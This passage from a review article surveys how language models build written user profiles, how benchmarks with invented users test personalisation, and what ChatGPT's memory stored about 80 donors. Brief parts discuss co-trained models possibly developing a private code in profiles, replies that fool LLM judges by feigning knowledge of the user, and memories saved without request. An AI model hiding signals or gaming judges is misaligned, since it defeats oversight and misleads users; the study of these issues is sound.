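Some of the tailoring is also clumsy. One reply about cutting welfare benefits ends with a section headed "Conclusion with your preferences in mind". When another user asked for the most offensive thing possible, GPT-4o declined "given your preferences", although the generic reply was also a refusal.

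### Rewarding the effect on the responder

PLUS trains a profile to help a reward model, but in use the profile goes to a responder. *POPI* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) drops the reward model and scores a profile by how it changes the responder's own probabilities for the two recorded replies. The loss has the same form as in PLUS, but the score r comes from DPO, which compares how likely the responder is to give a reply with the profile and how likely the original responder is to give it without one. The responder stays frozen in the first stage of training, so a profile gets a high reward if adding it to the prompt makes the chosen reply more likely relative to the rejected one. The writer produces several profiles for the same user, and training favours those that score above the group's average, so it doesn't require a critic. An optional second stage freezes the writer and trains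 the responder on the finished profiles with the same loss.

Three of the test sets have invented users. ELIX tests scientific explanations at five educational levels, Review tests reviews of a certain sentiment and length, and Roleplay covers conversations with more varied characters. The profile writer works from four past choices, or eight in Roleplay. GPT-4o then reads the hidden description of the user and picks the better of two replies. The figures below are win rates against the same responder with no information about the user, so 50% means no benefit.

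| Added to the prompt | ELIX, 3B responder | Review, 3B | Roleplay, 3B | ELIX, eight other models | Review, eight others | Roleplay, eight others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw past choices | 49.3% | 53.5% | 35.3% | 63.1% | 62.9% | 43.0% |
| Untrained profile | 47.4% | 57.7% | 39.4% | 55.8% | 54.3% | 47.6% |
| POPI profile | 63.8% | 81.0% | 55.4% | 70.8% | 79.9% | 52.6% |

The raw choices took up about 3,000 tokens, and the POPI profiles between 53 and 321. The writer had trained with a small Llama model, but the right half of the table shows that its profiles also helped eight models that had played no part in training, including Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4o-mini. On ELIX, their average win rate was higher than the 64.0% for profiles from a 90-billion-parameter Llama model that had not been trained to write them. Chen and colleagues call this ability to help other models generator-transferability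 and treat it as a test. A method fails if its profiles help only the model used in training, because the writer has then learned that model's quirks.

By this standard, the profiles nearly failed on Roleplay. They helped five of the eight models, and with Claude 4 Sonnet the tailored replies won only 37.6% of the time. On ELIX, two of the strongest models did better with the raw choices than with the profile, which may be because a capable model doesn't need a summary of four examples. DeepSeek-R1 won 79.4% of the time with the choices and 70.9% with the profile, and Claude won 72.4% and 70.2% respectively.

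In the second stage, training the responder on ELIX raised its accuracy on recorded choices from 71.5% to 80.1% but barely changed the win rate of its replies, which went from 63.8% to 64.0%. On Roleplay, two rival methods based on user embeddings had nearly the same accuracy (66.8% and 66.6%), but their replies won 65.3% and 28.4% of comparisons. (Accuracy here means favouring the chosen reply by more than the original model does, so these figures are not comparable with those for PLUS.) Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* that this mismatch between accuracy and reply quality is a general problem. Training a responder for each user is often too expensive, so developers use a personalised reward model to steer the wording as the reply is generated. Rezk and colleagues find that accuracy at ranking finished replies, which is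 what PLUS improved on UltraFeedback, is a very poor guide to which reward model will steer well.

Reinforcement learning from prediction feedback (RLPF) rewards a summary when another model can use it to predict what the user does next. Nam and colleagues call RLPF the closest precedent for PLUS and note that its predictor, unlike PLUS's, stays fixed. A fixed predictor gives the profile writer a steady target, but it can't learn to use kinds of detail that it couldn't use at the start.

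RLPA works without recorded choices. The model talks to a simulated user and builds a profile during the conversation. It receives a profile reward when the profile matches the description used to simulate the user, and a response reward for replies that suit the profile. PLUS has no equivalent of the profile reward because nobody has a correct description of a real user to compare a profile with. RLPA therefore trains for accurate profiles, but only of simulated users, which are unreliable substitutes for real ones.

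### Whether the profile has to be written down

A responder trained on raw histories might learn to pick out what matters without putting it into words. Chen and colleagues found some evidence for this in AlignX, a large collection of forum discussions. They trained one responder on the original information about each user and another on POPI profiles. The first was more accurate in all four test groups. When the information was a mixture of demographic details, old posts and past choices, the first scored 74.6% and the second 71.1%. The profile was about a ninth as long as the original, so losing three and a half points is reasonable. When the information was only demographic, the profile was longer than the original (188 tokens against 105), and the responder trained on profiles was still slightly less accurate (90.4% against 92.5%).

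Tang, Akyürek and colleagues (2025) reached a different answer in *WikiPersonas*. A later version of their paper uses the question as its title, *Is Active Persona Inference Necessary for Aligning Small Models to Personal Preferences?* Active inference means writing out the person's preferences, while the passive alternative gives the model the person's past choices and leaves it to work out what they have in common.

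The dataset covers 50 famous people, such as the American senator Bernie Sanders, because their inferred preferences can be checked to some extent against public knowledge. GPT-4 wrote the questions, half specific to each person and half on subjects where the people would disagree. Zephyr, a model with 7 billion parameters, wrote the candidate answers without knowing who was asking. GPT-4 then predicted which answer each person would prefer, and human annotators agreed with its choices 78% of the time. Each person has 100 preference pairs for training and 100 for testing.

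Tang and colleagues trained a single responder on four fifths of the people and tested it on the rest, repeating this until everyone had been in the test group. They varied only the text in front of the question. For unseen people, profiles written by GPT-4 worked better than those by Zephyr, and both worked better than raw past choices. A learned embedding did well on the personal questions but poorly on the divisive ones. Tang and colleagues suspect that embeddings place opposite statements, such as "I like lamp" and "I don't like lamp", close together.

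Tang and colleagues also had GPT-4 play the role of each person and compare newly written replies to two questions. With a GPT-4 profile, the trained responder beat the same responder without one 68% of the time. Untrained Zephyr with a profile beat itself without one 45% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance with about 100 comparisons. Apparently, a small model has to learn to use a profile before it benefits from one. The trained model's scores on tests of safety, reasoning and factual knowledge also varied by up to 10% depending on whose profile it was given, and returned close to the original model's when the profile was removed. The researchers suggest leaving profiles out when a question has an objective answer.

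They conclude that writing the preferences down helps small models, provided that a good writer does it. But the comparison with raw choices is uneven. The raw condition contained two past choices and the profiles drew on four, so some of the advantage may come from the extra evidence. In POPI's AlignX experiment, where both responders drew on the same information, the raw version did better. SynthesizeMe's larger judge also gained from examples but not from persona text. The case for a written profile is strongest when the responder is small, the history is long or someone wants to read and correct the profile.

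### A useful profile and a true one

Apart from RLPA's profile reward, none of these training signals checks whether a profile is true. Chen and colleagues derive a limit on how low their loss can go:

L ≥ C − I(choice; z | x).

C is a constant, and I is the information about the user's choice that the profile z adds to what the prompt provides. A profile can lower this limit only by making the choice more predictable. Two profiles that make it equally predictable are equally good by this measure, even if one is false.

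Stereotypes can meet this standard. Suppose that 100 invented people once asked for meatless dinners, and that 70 of them prefer replies that mention the climate. The writer puts "cares about the environment" into all 100 profiles. The reward model learns a gap of about 0.85, which corresponds to a 70% chance, and the average reward is −0.61, compared with −0.69 without any information. The sentence improves the reward even if it is false for the other 30, who may include Nora. "Once asked for meatless dinners" is true of everybody and would earn the same average reward once the reward model had learned what it implies. Training therefore doesn't favor the true sentence. The difference matters when a responder takes the profile literally and adds carbon footprints to Nora's recipes.

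Two models that train together could develop a private code. If the writer put "likes concise answers" into the profile of every cat lover and nobody else, PLUS's reward model could learn to treat it as meaning "cats" and predict perfectly. The penalty for drifting from the original language model makes this less likely, and POPI's frozen responder can't learn a new code during the first stage. The transfer results are better evidence against a code, since GPT-4o-mini had no chance to learn one. Tang and colleagues tried giving each person a meaningless identifying tag, which helped the responder little even with people it had trained on, so arbitrary codes seem hard to learn from this amount of data. But passing a profile to another model doesn't expose a stereotype, because the other model has probably learned the same stereotype from similar text.

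Chen and colleagues give an example of another way a useful profile can go wrong. The hidden user is a middle-school pupil who asks how a thermostat works. The POPI profile calls for simple definitions and an informal tone, and adds that replies "may lack technical jargon or technical accuracy". The reply then states that when a room is too hot, the thermostat turns on the heating "to warm it back down". A 3B model could have made this mistake without the profile. But the pupil's past choices presumably favoured simple explanations, and the profile went further by allowing inaccurate ones.

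Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Multi-Persona Induction from User Behavioral Logs*, directly reward the profile writer for true descriptions. Their histories are searches, clicks and purchases rather than conversations, and include logs from a large Korean online service. A model first condenses each day's activity into short notes about what the user was trying to do. The profile writer then groups these notes and describes each group with a label and a few supporting sentences. Each description comes with a list of the notes behind it, which the prompted profiles lacked.

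An LLM judge J scores how well the evidence E supports the label and each of the K sentences, from 0 to 1:

truth = ½ [J(label, E) + (1/K) Σ J(sentence_k, E)].

Suppose the evidence is Nora's request for a French message to her hotel. The label "language learner" might score 0.2, the sentence "asked for a French message to a hotel" 1.0 and "studies French regularly" 0.1. The two sentences average 0.55, and averaging that with the label's 0.2 gives a truth score of 0.375. Dropping the claim about studying would raise the score. The full reward also depends on how many of the notes fit the label, how similar the grouped notes are, whether the groups are a sensible size and whether the profile accounts for most of the history. The writer produces many candidate profiles in advance, and training shifts probability towards the ones with higher rewards.

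Choi and colleagues trained on 500 users per dataset and used GPT-5.1, which played no part in the training, to judge the test profiles. On the Korean logs, a trained Gemma model with 27 billion parameters scored 0.893 for truth. Claude 4.5 scored 0.769 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.725 when prompted with the same instructions. The trained model also led by more than 0.13 on the two public datasets. In one example, the model labelled a user "practical homemaker and household manager" before training. Afterwards it wrote "household shopper with frequent Costco use" and dropped two notes that didn't fit.

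The more truthful profiles were also better at prediction. Choi and colleagues used each description to search a pool of about 44,000 items, and checked whether the top 100 included something the user opened the following week. The hit rate was 74% for the trained model, 64% for GPT-5.1 and 50% for Gemma before training. The truth reward contributed little to this improvement. Removing it lowered the truth score from 0.893 to 0.840, but the hit rate only fell from 73.7% to 72.6%. Removing the reward for similar notes lowered the hit rate much more, to 68.8%. In this setting, rewarding truth did not make the profiles less useful, but rewarding usefulness alone would have done little to encourage truthfulness.

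A claim counts as "true" here if a language model judges that the listed evidence supports it. The profile writer chooses that evidence. If nine notes suggest that a user is a vegetarian and a tenth records an order for steak, the writer can leave out the steak, and the judge won't see it. The reward for covering the history is a partial safeguard, but it reaches its maximum once the profile accounts for 70% of the notes. The judge also reads the daily notes rather than the original logs, so it can't catch mistakes in the notes. Users could have caught both kinds of error, but they took no part in the evaluation.

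## Benchmarks with invented users

Several benchmarks use invented users, which gives developers a correct description of each user. For example, a language model might invent a woman who dislikes gyms and then write her chats with an assistant. The developer knows what a profile based on those chats should include, and can mark a later reply wrong if it recommends a gym. Most of these benchmarks give the responding model the raw history instead of a profile, so they test whether a model can find and use a preference, and only indirectly whether a written profile would help.

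### From a one-line character to a marked reply

Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Natural Personalization*, used GPT-4.1 to build the RealPref benchmark. They started with one-sentence character descriptions from PersonaHub, a public collection of a billion. GPT-4.1 expanded each into a biography with dated life events and added ten preferences, each explained by an event. For example, one woman avoids gym workouts because she finds them monotonous, and would rather dance at community events. GPT-4.1 then wrote chats that reveal this preference, and the researchers mixed in unrelated chats to lengthen the history. At the end of the history, she asks how she could stay active in her free time. The question must not hint at the preference, so an assistant without the history would probably suggest a gym.

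Each of these preferences comes in four versions, from explicit to implicit. In the first three, the user states it outright, mentions it while discussing something else, or only hints at it, for example by wondering how anyone drags themselves onto a treadmill every day. In the fourth version, the evidence is spread over several chats. For example, the user is willing to try the gym, then can't keep it up, then feels great after a dance class.

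A program can mark multiple-choice answers without an LLM judge, but the options may reveal the answer. For the dancer, three of the four options are structured workouts and the fourth is dancing. When Guo and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite the questions and options without the chats, it chose correctly 56.3% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. With yes/no questions about a single option, it got 54.6%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Guo and colleagues therefore prefer open-ended replies, which Claude Sonnet 4 rates from 1 to 5 for awareness of the preference, alignment with it and general quality.

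*Know Me, Respond to Me* (Jiang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) introduces PersonaMem, whose invented users change over time. For example, a user who loves pizza discovers a gluten allergy several sessions later, so the right answer to a question about dinner depends on when they ask it. The wrong options rely on outdated or irrelevant facts. *Exploring the Potential of LLMs as Personalized Assistants* (Mok, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces HiCUPID, which has 1,500 invented users, each with 25 tastes or opinions, five background facts and ten appointments. GPT-4o compares a model's reply with a tailored answer that GPT-4o wrote in advance. A win earns one point and a tie half a point, so a model that always ties scores 50 out of 100. For appointments, GPT-4o checks only whether the reply takes the schedule into account.

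*LikeBench* (Rahman, Sun and colleagues, 2025) replaces fixed histories with live conversation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet plays a user with a detailed hidden personality, talks to the model under test and rates every reply on seven qualities, including humour, length and how naturally the model brings up personal details.

| Benchmark | Size | What earns points | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaMem (2025) | 20 people, over 180 histories of up to 60 sessions, about 6,000 questions | Picking the one reply in four that fits the person's current situation | 52% for GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 1.5 Flash; chance is 25% |
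| HiCUPID (2025) | 1,500 people with 40 chats and 40 questions each | Matching or beating a prepared tailored answer | 28 for GPT-4o-mini, 44 for a small Llama trained on the benchmark's own examples |
| LikeBench (2025) | 50 people, ten sessions of five turns each | The simulated user's ratings from 1 to 5 | 3.94 for GPT-5, the best of five models |
| RealPref (2026) | 100 people, 1,300 preferences | Choosing or writing a reply that respects the preference | 82% for GPT-5 mini on yes/no questions with evidence spread over several chats; chance is 50% |

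The 2025 scores are out of date because newer models have replaced nearly all the models in those rows, but the pattern of errors may last longer. In PersonaMem, the 15 models averaged 72% when they had to recall why a preference had changed, but 36% when they had to apply what they knew to a new situation. When the user asked for something they hadn't tried before, the average was 18%, which is below chance. Perhaps the models tended to choose options that mentioned familiar things, even though the user wanted something new.

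In RealPref, GPT-5's replies got worse as preferences became less explicit and as unrelated chats lengthened the history from about 2,000 tokens to 142,000. The quality of some weaker models' replies hardly changed. Guo and colleagues think those models were making little use of the preferences in the first place.

### Stored facts and running profiles

Three of these benchmarks include a test of something close to a profile. Mem0 is a memory tool that has a model extract facts from past chats and store them as text. In PersonaMem, GPT-4o usually did better with the five past messages most similar to the question than with five facts from Mem0. In RealPref, Mem0 did better for implicit preferences. Guo and colleagues tested a large Qwen model, whose awareness score for preferences spread over several chats was 3.70 with similar past messages and 4.29 with Mem0. For preferences stated outright,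 the scores were 4.45 and 4.48.

These results are compatible. Retrieving a single message is enough when the user states the preference there, but a preference that emerges over three chats isn't contained in any one message, so the system has to combine the pieces beforehand. This is the best argument for a written profile in these benchmarks, although the RealPref comparison was small and relied on a second model, GPT-5 mini, for the extraction.

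Rahman and colleagues also had models keep a profile of the user's personality and conversational style and update it after every turn. GPT-5's rating rose from 3.94 to 4.06 and Claude Sonnet 4's from 3.83 to 3.91, while the other three models did not improve. These gains of about 0.1 are modest compared with the 95% margins of error on GPT-5's seven separate ratings, which range from 0.09 to 0.31.

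Models that remembered more about a user didn't always get better ratings. At the end of the conversations, the researchers asked each model to list what it had learned about the user and checked the list against the dialogue and the hidden personality. Qwen3 listed 43 correct facts per person with 93% accuracy and DeepSeek R1 listed 17 with 86% accuracy, but the simulated users rated DeepSeek R1 28% higher. None of the models became steadily more likeable over the ten sessions, and GPT-5's average gain per session was close to zero.

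### Tastes assigned at random

A model can gain points on these tests by relying on stereotypes. If the model that invents the users assumes that enthusiastic people like chatty replies, a responder that makes the same assumption will seem to have inferred their preferences. A well-written reply may also score well with an LLM judge regardless of the user. *APM* (Arbitrary Preference Mapping; Spohn, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) introduces a benchmark in which neither advantage raises scores on average.

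Each APM user has a trait that shows in how they write, such as being enthusiastic, verbose or anxious. There are ten traits, each with an opposite, and ten styles that a reply can have, such as persuasive, casual or elaborate. Write a for the list of a user's traits, with +1 for a trait, −1 for its opposite and 0 for neither. A table of numbers C, the mapping, turns traits into tastes:

p = C a.

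Here p_j is how much the user wants style j, and a negative value means they want to avoid it. The researchers draw C at random for each run and hide it from the methods under test. In the main experiments, each trait affects the preference for exactly one style, and that preference is equally likely to be positive or negative. For example, enthusiastic users may like persuasive replies in one run and dislike casual ones in the next.

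To create the histories, a model called gpt-oss-120b rewrites ordinary prompts in each user's manner. The users never say what they like. The same model then acts as the judge, but with a narrow job. It rates how persuasive a reply is, how casual and so on, each from 1 to 10, and does not have to imagine what anybody would enjoy. If J_j(y) is the rating of reply y for style j, the reply earns

r = Σ_j p_j J_j(y).

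Suppose there are only two traits, enthusiastic and verbose, and two styles, persuasive and casual. Two ways to pair traits with styles and four combinations of signs give eight possible mappings. For a user who is enthusiastic and neither verbose nor terse, these mappings produce only four distinct tastes, all equally likely.

Three models reply to this user. The generic model's reply scores 6 for both persuasive and casual. The guessing model treats enthusiasm as a sign that a user likes a casual tone, and its reply scores 5 for persuasive and 9 for casual. The informed model has learned the mapping from traits to preferred styles, so its reply scores either 9 or 2 on the one style that matters and 6 on the other.

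| What the user turns out to want | Generic reply | Guesser | Informed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive | +6 | +5 | +9 |
| Not persuasive | −6 | −5 | −2 |
| Casual | +6 | +9 | +9 |
| Not casual | −6 | −9 | −2 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | +3.5 |

The guesser beats the generic reply in two rows and loses in two. Even if a more lenient judge added two points to all the guesser's ratings, the gains and losses would both grow and the average would still be zero. The informed model beats the generic reply in every row.

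The general proof takes one step. A reply written without any knowledge of C is statistically independent of it, so each term in the expected reward splits into two factors:

E[C_ji a_i J_j(y)] = E[C_ji] E[a_i J_j(y)] = 0,

because every entry of C averages zero. Spohn and colleagues state this for a model that ignores the user's history. The same step covers a guesser that reads the history and applies a stereotype, provided that it has had no feedback on what these users like. Chance performance holds only on average, though. A lucky guesser can do well under a single mapping, which is why they average over ten.

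A method can learn C only from feedback. It trains on 4,000 users who score trial replies and whose tastes all follow the same mapping from traits to preferences. It is then tested on 1,000 new users, with two past prompts from each and no scores. For each new user, it has to infer a trait from the prompts and use what it learned about the preferences of training users with that trait.

The researchers tried three approaches. Routing trains a small classifier to predict from a user's prompts which style matters most and whether the user wants it. The responder then receives an instruction such as "be persuasive", which is in effect a profile with one attribute. Retrieval finds the three most similar training users and shows the responder either their liked and disliked replies or a written summary of their tastes. The third approach turns the user's history into a learned embedding. The table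 gives the number of wins per loss against a generic reply, so 1 means no benefit.

| Method | Llama 3.1, 8B | Qwen 3.5, 27B |
|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Replies from similar users | 0.99 | 1.17 |
| Written summaries of similar users' tastes | 0.98 | 1.16 |
| Learned embedding | 1.00 | not reported |
| Routing | 1.40 | 1.79 |
| Routing with the true style supplied | 1.64 | 2.88 |

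With Qwen, routing won 64% of the comparisons that had a winner, and supplying the true style raised this to 74%. Even a correct instruction can't win every time, because a short factual question leaves little room for style and a generic reply sometimes suits the user by luck. With four past prompts instead of two, routing improved to 2.21 wins per loss and the written summaries to 1.23. But routing lowered Qwen's accuracy on a test of age bias from 92.9% to 78.8%.

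APM's protection against stereotypes has drawbacks. A prompted profile writer could correctly report that a user "is enthusiastic" and score nothing, because the description doesn't reveal what enthusiastic people want in that run. Real tastes also aren't random. Someone who writes terse prompts may well want short replies, and a system that notices this deserves some credit. APM measures how well a method learns an unfamiliar pattern from feedback, which is only part of what a good profile writer does.

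### Can a model judge for somebody else?

In *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (2024), Dong, Hu and Collier gave models short descriptions of people and compared the models' judgments with those of the people themselves. Agreement was low and inconsistent, partly because the descriptions contained too little information to predict from. Agreement was much higher in cases where the model's stated confidence was high.

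Spohn and colleagues have since found that judges can reward replies that only pretend to know the user, and that a fuller description of the user reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. They told Qwen 3.5 to write as if it knew the user well, without giving it any information about the user, and asked gpt-oss-120b to rate 100 such replies for personalisation. When the judge had no description of the user, the average rose from 1.90 for ordinary replies to 8.89. When it had a detailed persona to check against, the average still rose from 0.81 to 1.78. (The scale is supposed to start at 1, so the judge must sometimes have given zeros.) Its rating of the replies' general quality fell from 8.06 to 6.46.

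Some benchmarks are designed to reward replies that show they draw on what the user has said before. In RealPref's scoring guide for awareness, every score above 1 requires the reply to mention the preference. If a user who likes dancing asks how to stay active and the assistant suggests a dance class without mentioning that preference, as a friend might, the reply scores badly on this measure. Claude's ratings of 100 replies correlated at 0.85 to 0.89 with a human judge's. The human judges had first practised with the same guide, so the correlation shows that Claude applies the guide much as a person would. It doesn't show whether users want to hear their preferences repeated back to them.

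The HiCUPID evaluation has a similar limitation. Mok and colleagues recruited ten people per model to compare its replies with the prepared tailored answers, who preferred the tailored answers more than 60% of the time. However, the instructions named personalisation as a main criterion, and the tailored answers came from a strong model that had been given all the relevant facts. Many evaluators remarked that people could prefer a general reply to an over-personalised one. GPT-4o also judged the tailored answers better, but it ranked GPT-4o-mini as the model that came closest to them, while the human evaluators ranked Llama first. With 100 questions, the gaps are small enough to be due to chance.

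Later comparisons with people who judged replies written for themselves found larger gaps, as did comparisons of simulated users with the people they imitated.

### Answer keys without a person behind them

A synthetic benchmark can treat a model's inference about a user as fact. RealPref gives each user ten preferences, plus three that GPT-4.1 inferred from them. For example, the answer key lists one woman as disliking formulaic blockbusters because she likes street food, quirky hotels and theatrical make-up. The researchers checked that such inferences were reasonable, and this one is, but many people with those tastes enjoy blockbusters, and an invented user can't be asked whether she does. A model that makes the same inferences as GPT-4.1 will score well. Similarly, one of PersonaMem's sample answers offers weekly lunchbox deliveries to a user who had praised the fixed schedule of a yoga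 class.

The risk is greatest when one model does several jobs. GPT-4o wrote HiCUPID's conversations and answers and also judged the replies. In LikeBench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet invented the people, played them and rated the replies. Rahman and colleagues saw no sign that it favoured itself, since it came fourth out of five. But the same assumptions about what a sceptical or cheerful person enjoys could still have shaped all three tasks, and their human check covered only five of the 50 invented people.

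Invented users also reveal their preferences more clearly than real ones do. People shown the relevant chats identified RealPref's implicit preferences 96% to 98% of the time. Guo and colleagues report this as proof that the questions are fair, and it is, but it also means that the chats contain little of the ambiguity in Nora's request for a French sentence, where the right conclusion was that there was nothing lasting to learn. If every question has a planted preference behind it, a model that tends to infer preferences where there are none will rarely lose points for doing so.

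Newer benchmarks address parts of this. *Learning What to Share and What to Personalize* (2026) describes PERMA as adding noise to conversations to imitate erratic users. *DynamicMem* (2026) tests a system at several points in a user's history and gives it credit only if it has replaced outdated facts. *HUSH-Bench* (2026) pairs each history with a matching reference without memory, and its scoring separates harmless adaptation from bringing up something private the user once mentioned.

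*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) came closest to using real behaviour. It started from more than a million records of what people viewed, liked or skipped on social media, and accepted a preference as lasting only with enough repeated evidence, such as 20 explicit actions. Some tasks require a personal fact that the user never shared, to test whether the model makes one up. Others need no personalisation. A reply fails a check if it says something like "I know you like X". This reverses the first PersonaMem, where a sample correct answer tells a user who has just eaten Italian food, "I thought you prefer Mediterranean food now."

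The 200 people in PersonaMem-v3 are still partly invented. To protect privacy, the underlying dataset pools the records of about ten people with similar interests and draws each new user's records from the pool. A preference supported by 20 recorded actions may therefore combine the habits of several people. GPT-5.5 then added careers, personalities and conversations. Jiang and colleagues tested recent systems, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and report that these systems still solve only a limited portion of the tasks. Adding a memory module reduced over-personalisation with some models and increased it with others.

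### The case for inventing people

Guo and colleagues call RealPref a "controlled diagnostic benchmark" and say that it does not completely simulate real behaviour. Researchers still use invented users, partly to save money. PersonaMem's conversations cost about $2 per person and topic, even for histories of a million tokens. Using GPT-4o to judge one model's HiCUPID replies cost about $26, so Mok and colleagues trained a small Llama model to imitate its judgments for less. Spohn and colleagues say that human judgments for all their experiments would have been prohibitively expensive. Invented chats also expose nobody's private life, and other researchers can rerun the same tests on later models.

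Control is a more important reason than cost to use invented users. Guo and colleagues can present the same preference in four ways, or move it 100,000 tokens further from the question, and attribute any change in the score to that one difference. Nobody can do this with real histories, because the users' preferences are unknown and no two people reveal them in the same way.

This makes failures more informative than successes. If the woman has said plainly that she can't stand gyms and the assistant recommends one, it has clearly made a mistake, and no survey of users is needed to show it. If the assistant recommends dancing, it passes, but a real person with the same history might have wanted to go for a walk.

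## What profiles of real users contain and how they differ between models

Researchers don't have a list of correct answers for real users, as they do for invented ones. But the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law, entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them, and some ChatGPT users have given their copies to researchers. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses these donations to study what ChatGPT had stored about 80 people.

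### What ChatGPT wrote down about 80 people

The participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits for paid studies, and each had held at least 100 conversations with ChatGPT. Their files contain an entry for each use of ChatGPT's "bio" tool, which saved short statements about the user for later chats. Dash and colleagues extracted these entries and matched each to the user message just before it. They found 2,050 entries from 65 of the 80 participants, or about 32 each. In conversations where ChatGPT saved anything, it did so after roughly one message in eleven.

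The paper's four main figures rest on different methods, and some are firmer than others.

| Figure | What it measures | How the researchers got it |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | Entries that the user had not asked for | Keyword search of the user's message |
| 28% | Entries containing personal data under the GDPR | GPT-4o, given the legal definitions |
| 52% | Entries about a mental state, such as a wish or an emotion | GPT-4o, given seven categories from psychology |
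| 84% | Average share of an entry's words that also occur in the user's history | Word matching |

An entry counted as requested if the user's message contained a phrase such as "remember", "save" or "add to memory". Only 84 entries met this test. The search would miss requests worded differently, and perhaps those in other languages, since the phrases printed in the paper are English and 60% of the participants lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain. But even if it missed two requests for every one it found, 88% of the entries would still be unrequested. OpenAI's description of saved memories in *How does "Reference saved memories" work?*, as details "you have explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember", therefore fits very few of these entries.

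The 28% figure is less reliable. The GDPR treats any information relating to an identifiable person as personal data, which arguably covers almost every sentence in a user's account, so GPT-4o must have applied the definition narrowly. Two of the researchers also coded 100 entries, and they agreed with each other 88% of the time but with GPT-4o only 74% of the time.

GPT-4o also classified 7% of the entries (about 143) under the GDPR's special categories, such as health and religion, and 35% of the participants had at least one entry about their health. OpenAI's stated policy was that ChatGPT would not store sensitive details unless the user asked. The search found only 84 requests to store anything, so if GPT-4o classified the entries correctly, at least about 59 of the sensitive ones were stored without a detected request.

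Most of the 52% of entries classed as "psychological insights" are less intimate than that term implies. The largest category, desires, covers any preference, wish or goal and appears in 73% of the psychological entries. An entry in another category, knowledge, says that a user "did not know what a Gantt chart was". Some entries are very personal, though. One records that the user has felt lonely despite having friends and family, and another records a fear of failure in career decisions. Emotions appear in about 7% of all entries.

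Word matching can't establish that the entries are mostly faithful to what people said, although Dash and colleagues conclude this from the 84%. The comparison text included all the user's earlier memories, and common words will turn up in any long history. When they compared an entry only with the message that triggered it, the overlap was 47%. A better guide is a second test, in which GPT-4o rated how well the user's history supported each entry. It judged that the user had stated 77% of the entries or said something close, that 14% were reasonable inferences, and that 5% had weak support and 4% had none. Two researchers checked 50 of these ratings and mostly agreed. Some of the unsupported entries may be correct, because ChatGPT had taken them from uploaded files that GPT-4o didn't receive.

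ChatGPT saved the weakly supported entry "User likes Nirvana" after someone asked for bands like Nirvana. The entry "is learning French" in Nora's profile is a similar mistake. If about one entry in eleven has weak or no support, a typical list of 32 contains roughly three such entries.

A well-supported entry can still be a poor attribute. "X is preparing for a job interview" was rated highly and was presumably true, but only for a few weeks. Another entry records that a user's occupation "has been changed" to creative director of a fashion brand, apparently because the user was revising a fictional character. The ratings came from a model and the researchers, not from the users themselves.

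Dash and colleagues suggest protecting users with a tool that rewords a question before ChatGPT receives it. For example, it changes "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" to a request for strategies for quitting cannabis. They report that over 94% of the reworded questions no longer tie the sensitive information to the user. However, ChatGPT can't tailor its answers to these facts about the user if it doesn't receive them.

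### How the three big assistants do it now

OpenAI has since redesigned its memory feature. According to *Dreaming*, OpenAI introduced saved memories in April 2024, and a year later a background process called dreaming began to draw on the chat history as well. In June 2026, OpenAI began rolling out a version in which this process writes the memory from many conversations at once. The audit counted only what the bio tool had saved, so it covers the older list but not anything dreaming had inferred.

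OpenAI says it made the change because the lists went out of date. Thurrott, a technology news site, quotes the company's example of a list that contains both "I'm training for a marathon" and "I sprained my ankle". The new process is supposed to account for the passage of time by changing "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026".

Claude's older memory was a summary of the user's chats that a model rewrote every 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude now saves separate topics during the conversation, and only some organisations still have the daily summary.

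Gemini draws on both facts that users save and their past chats. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* explains how users can enter facts for it to keep, and Google's help index lists pages on memory of past chats and on managing a "memory summary". *How Gemini Remembers You (and When It Won't)*, by MemoryPlugin, a company that sells memory software, says the feature is unavailable in the European Economic Area, the UK, Switzerland and Nigeria.

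| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it builds the profile | Background process that draws on many chats | Separate topics, saved during the chat | Learns from past chats; the user can add facts |
| What the user can view | A summary that may leave things out | Every stored topic | A memory summary and the facts the user added |
| How to correct it | Type a correction or highlight the passage | Edit the topic, or tell Claude in a chat | Edit or remove added facts |
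| What happens after deleting a chat | A saved memory made from it may remain | Entries made from it remain | The chat stops affecting replies after a short delay |

These differences matter to someone looking for a mistake in their profile. If Claude had saved a topic about Nora's French, she could find and delete it on the settings page, which Anthropic says lists everything Claude remembers. With ChatGPT she might not find it, because the summary may omit details that are less relevant or "unsuitable for the summary", according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. A button marked "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring the subject up but doesn't delete the original chat. To remove a saved fact completely, she would have to delete it from the saved memories and from every chat, file and connected app that mentions it.

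However, ChatGPT may list the sources a reply drew on, such as an old chat or email, below the reply. If it suggested a French film to Nora and listed the hotel chat as a source, she would have a good chance of spotting the error. OpenAI cautions that the list may not show everything that shaped the reply.

The companies also treat sensitive subjects differently. By default, Claude doesn't save anything about health, ethnicity, religion, politics or gender identity. Users can allow it to, and then get a notice each time it saves such information. Claude won't save some facts, including criminal history and immigration status, even if the user asks. OpenAI warns that sensitive information can appear in ChatGPT's memory if the user shares it, and recommends using an unpersonalised temporary chat to avoid this.

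None of the three companies appears to have published the instructions its profile writer follows, the rule for selecting which parts of a profile reach the responder, or an error rate checked by the users themselves. OpenAI has released some scores of its own. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives them as 82.8% for recalling facts, up from 67.9% in 2025, and 71.3% for following preferences, up from 55.3%. Both measure whether ChatGPT uses stored information when it should, but not how often it uses such information inappropriately.

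### Three systems describe the same ten people

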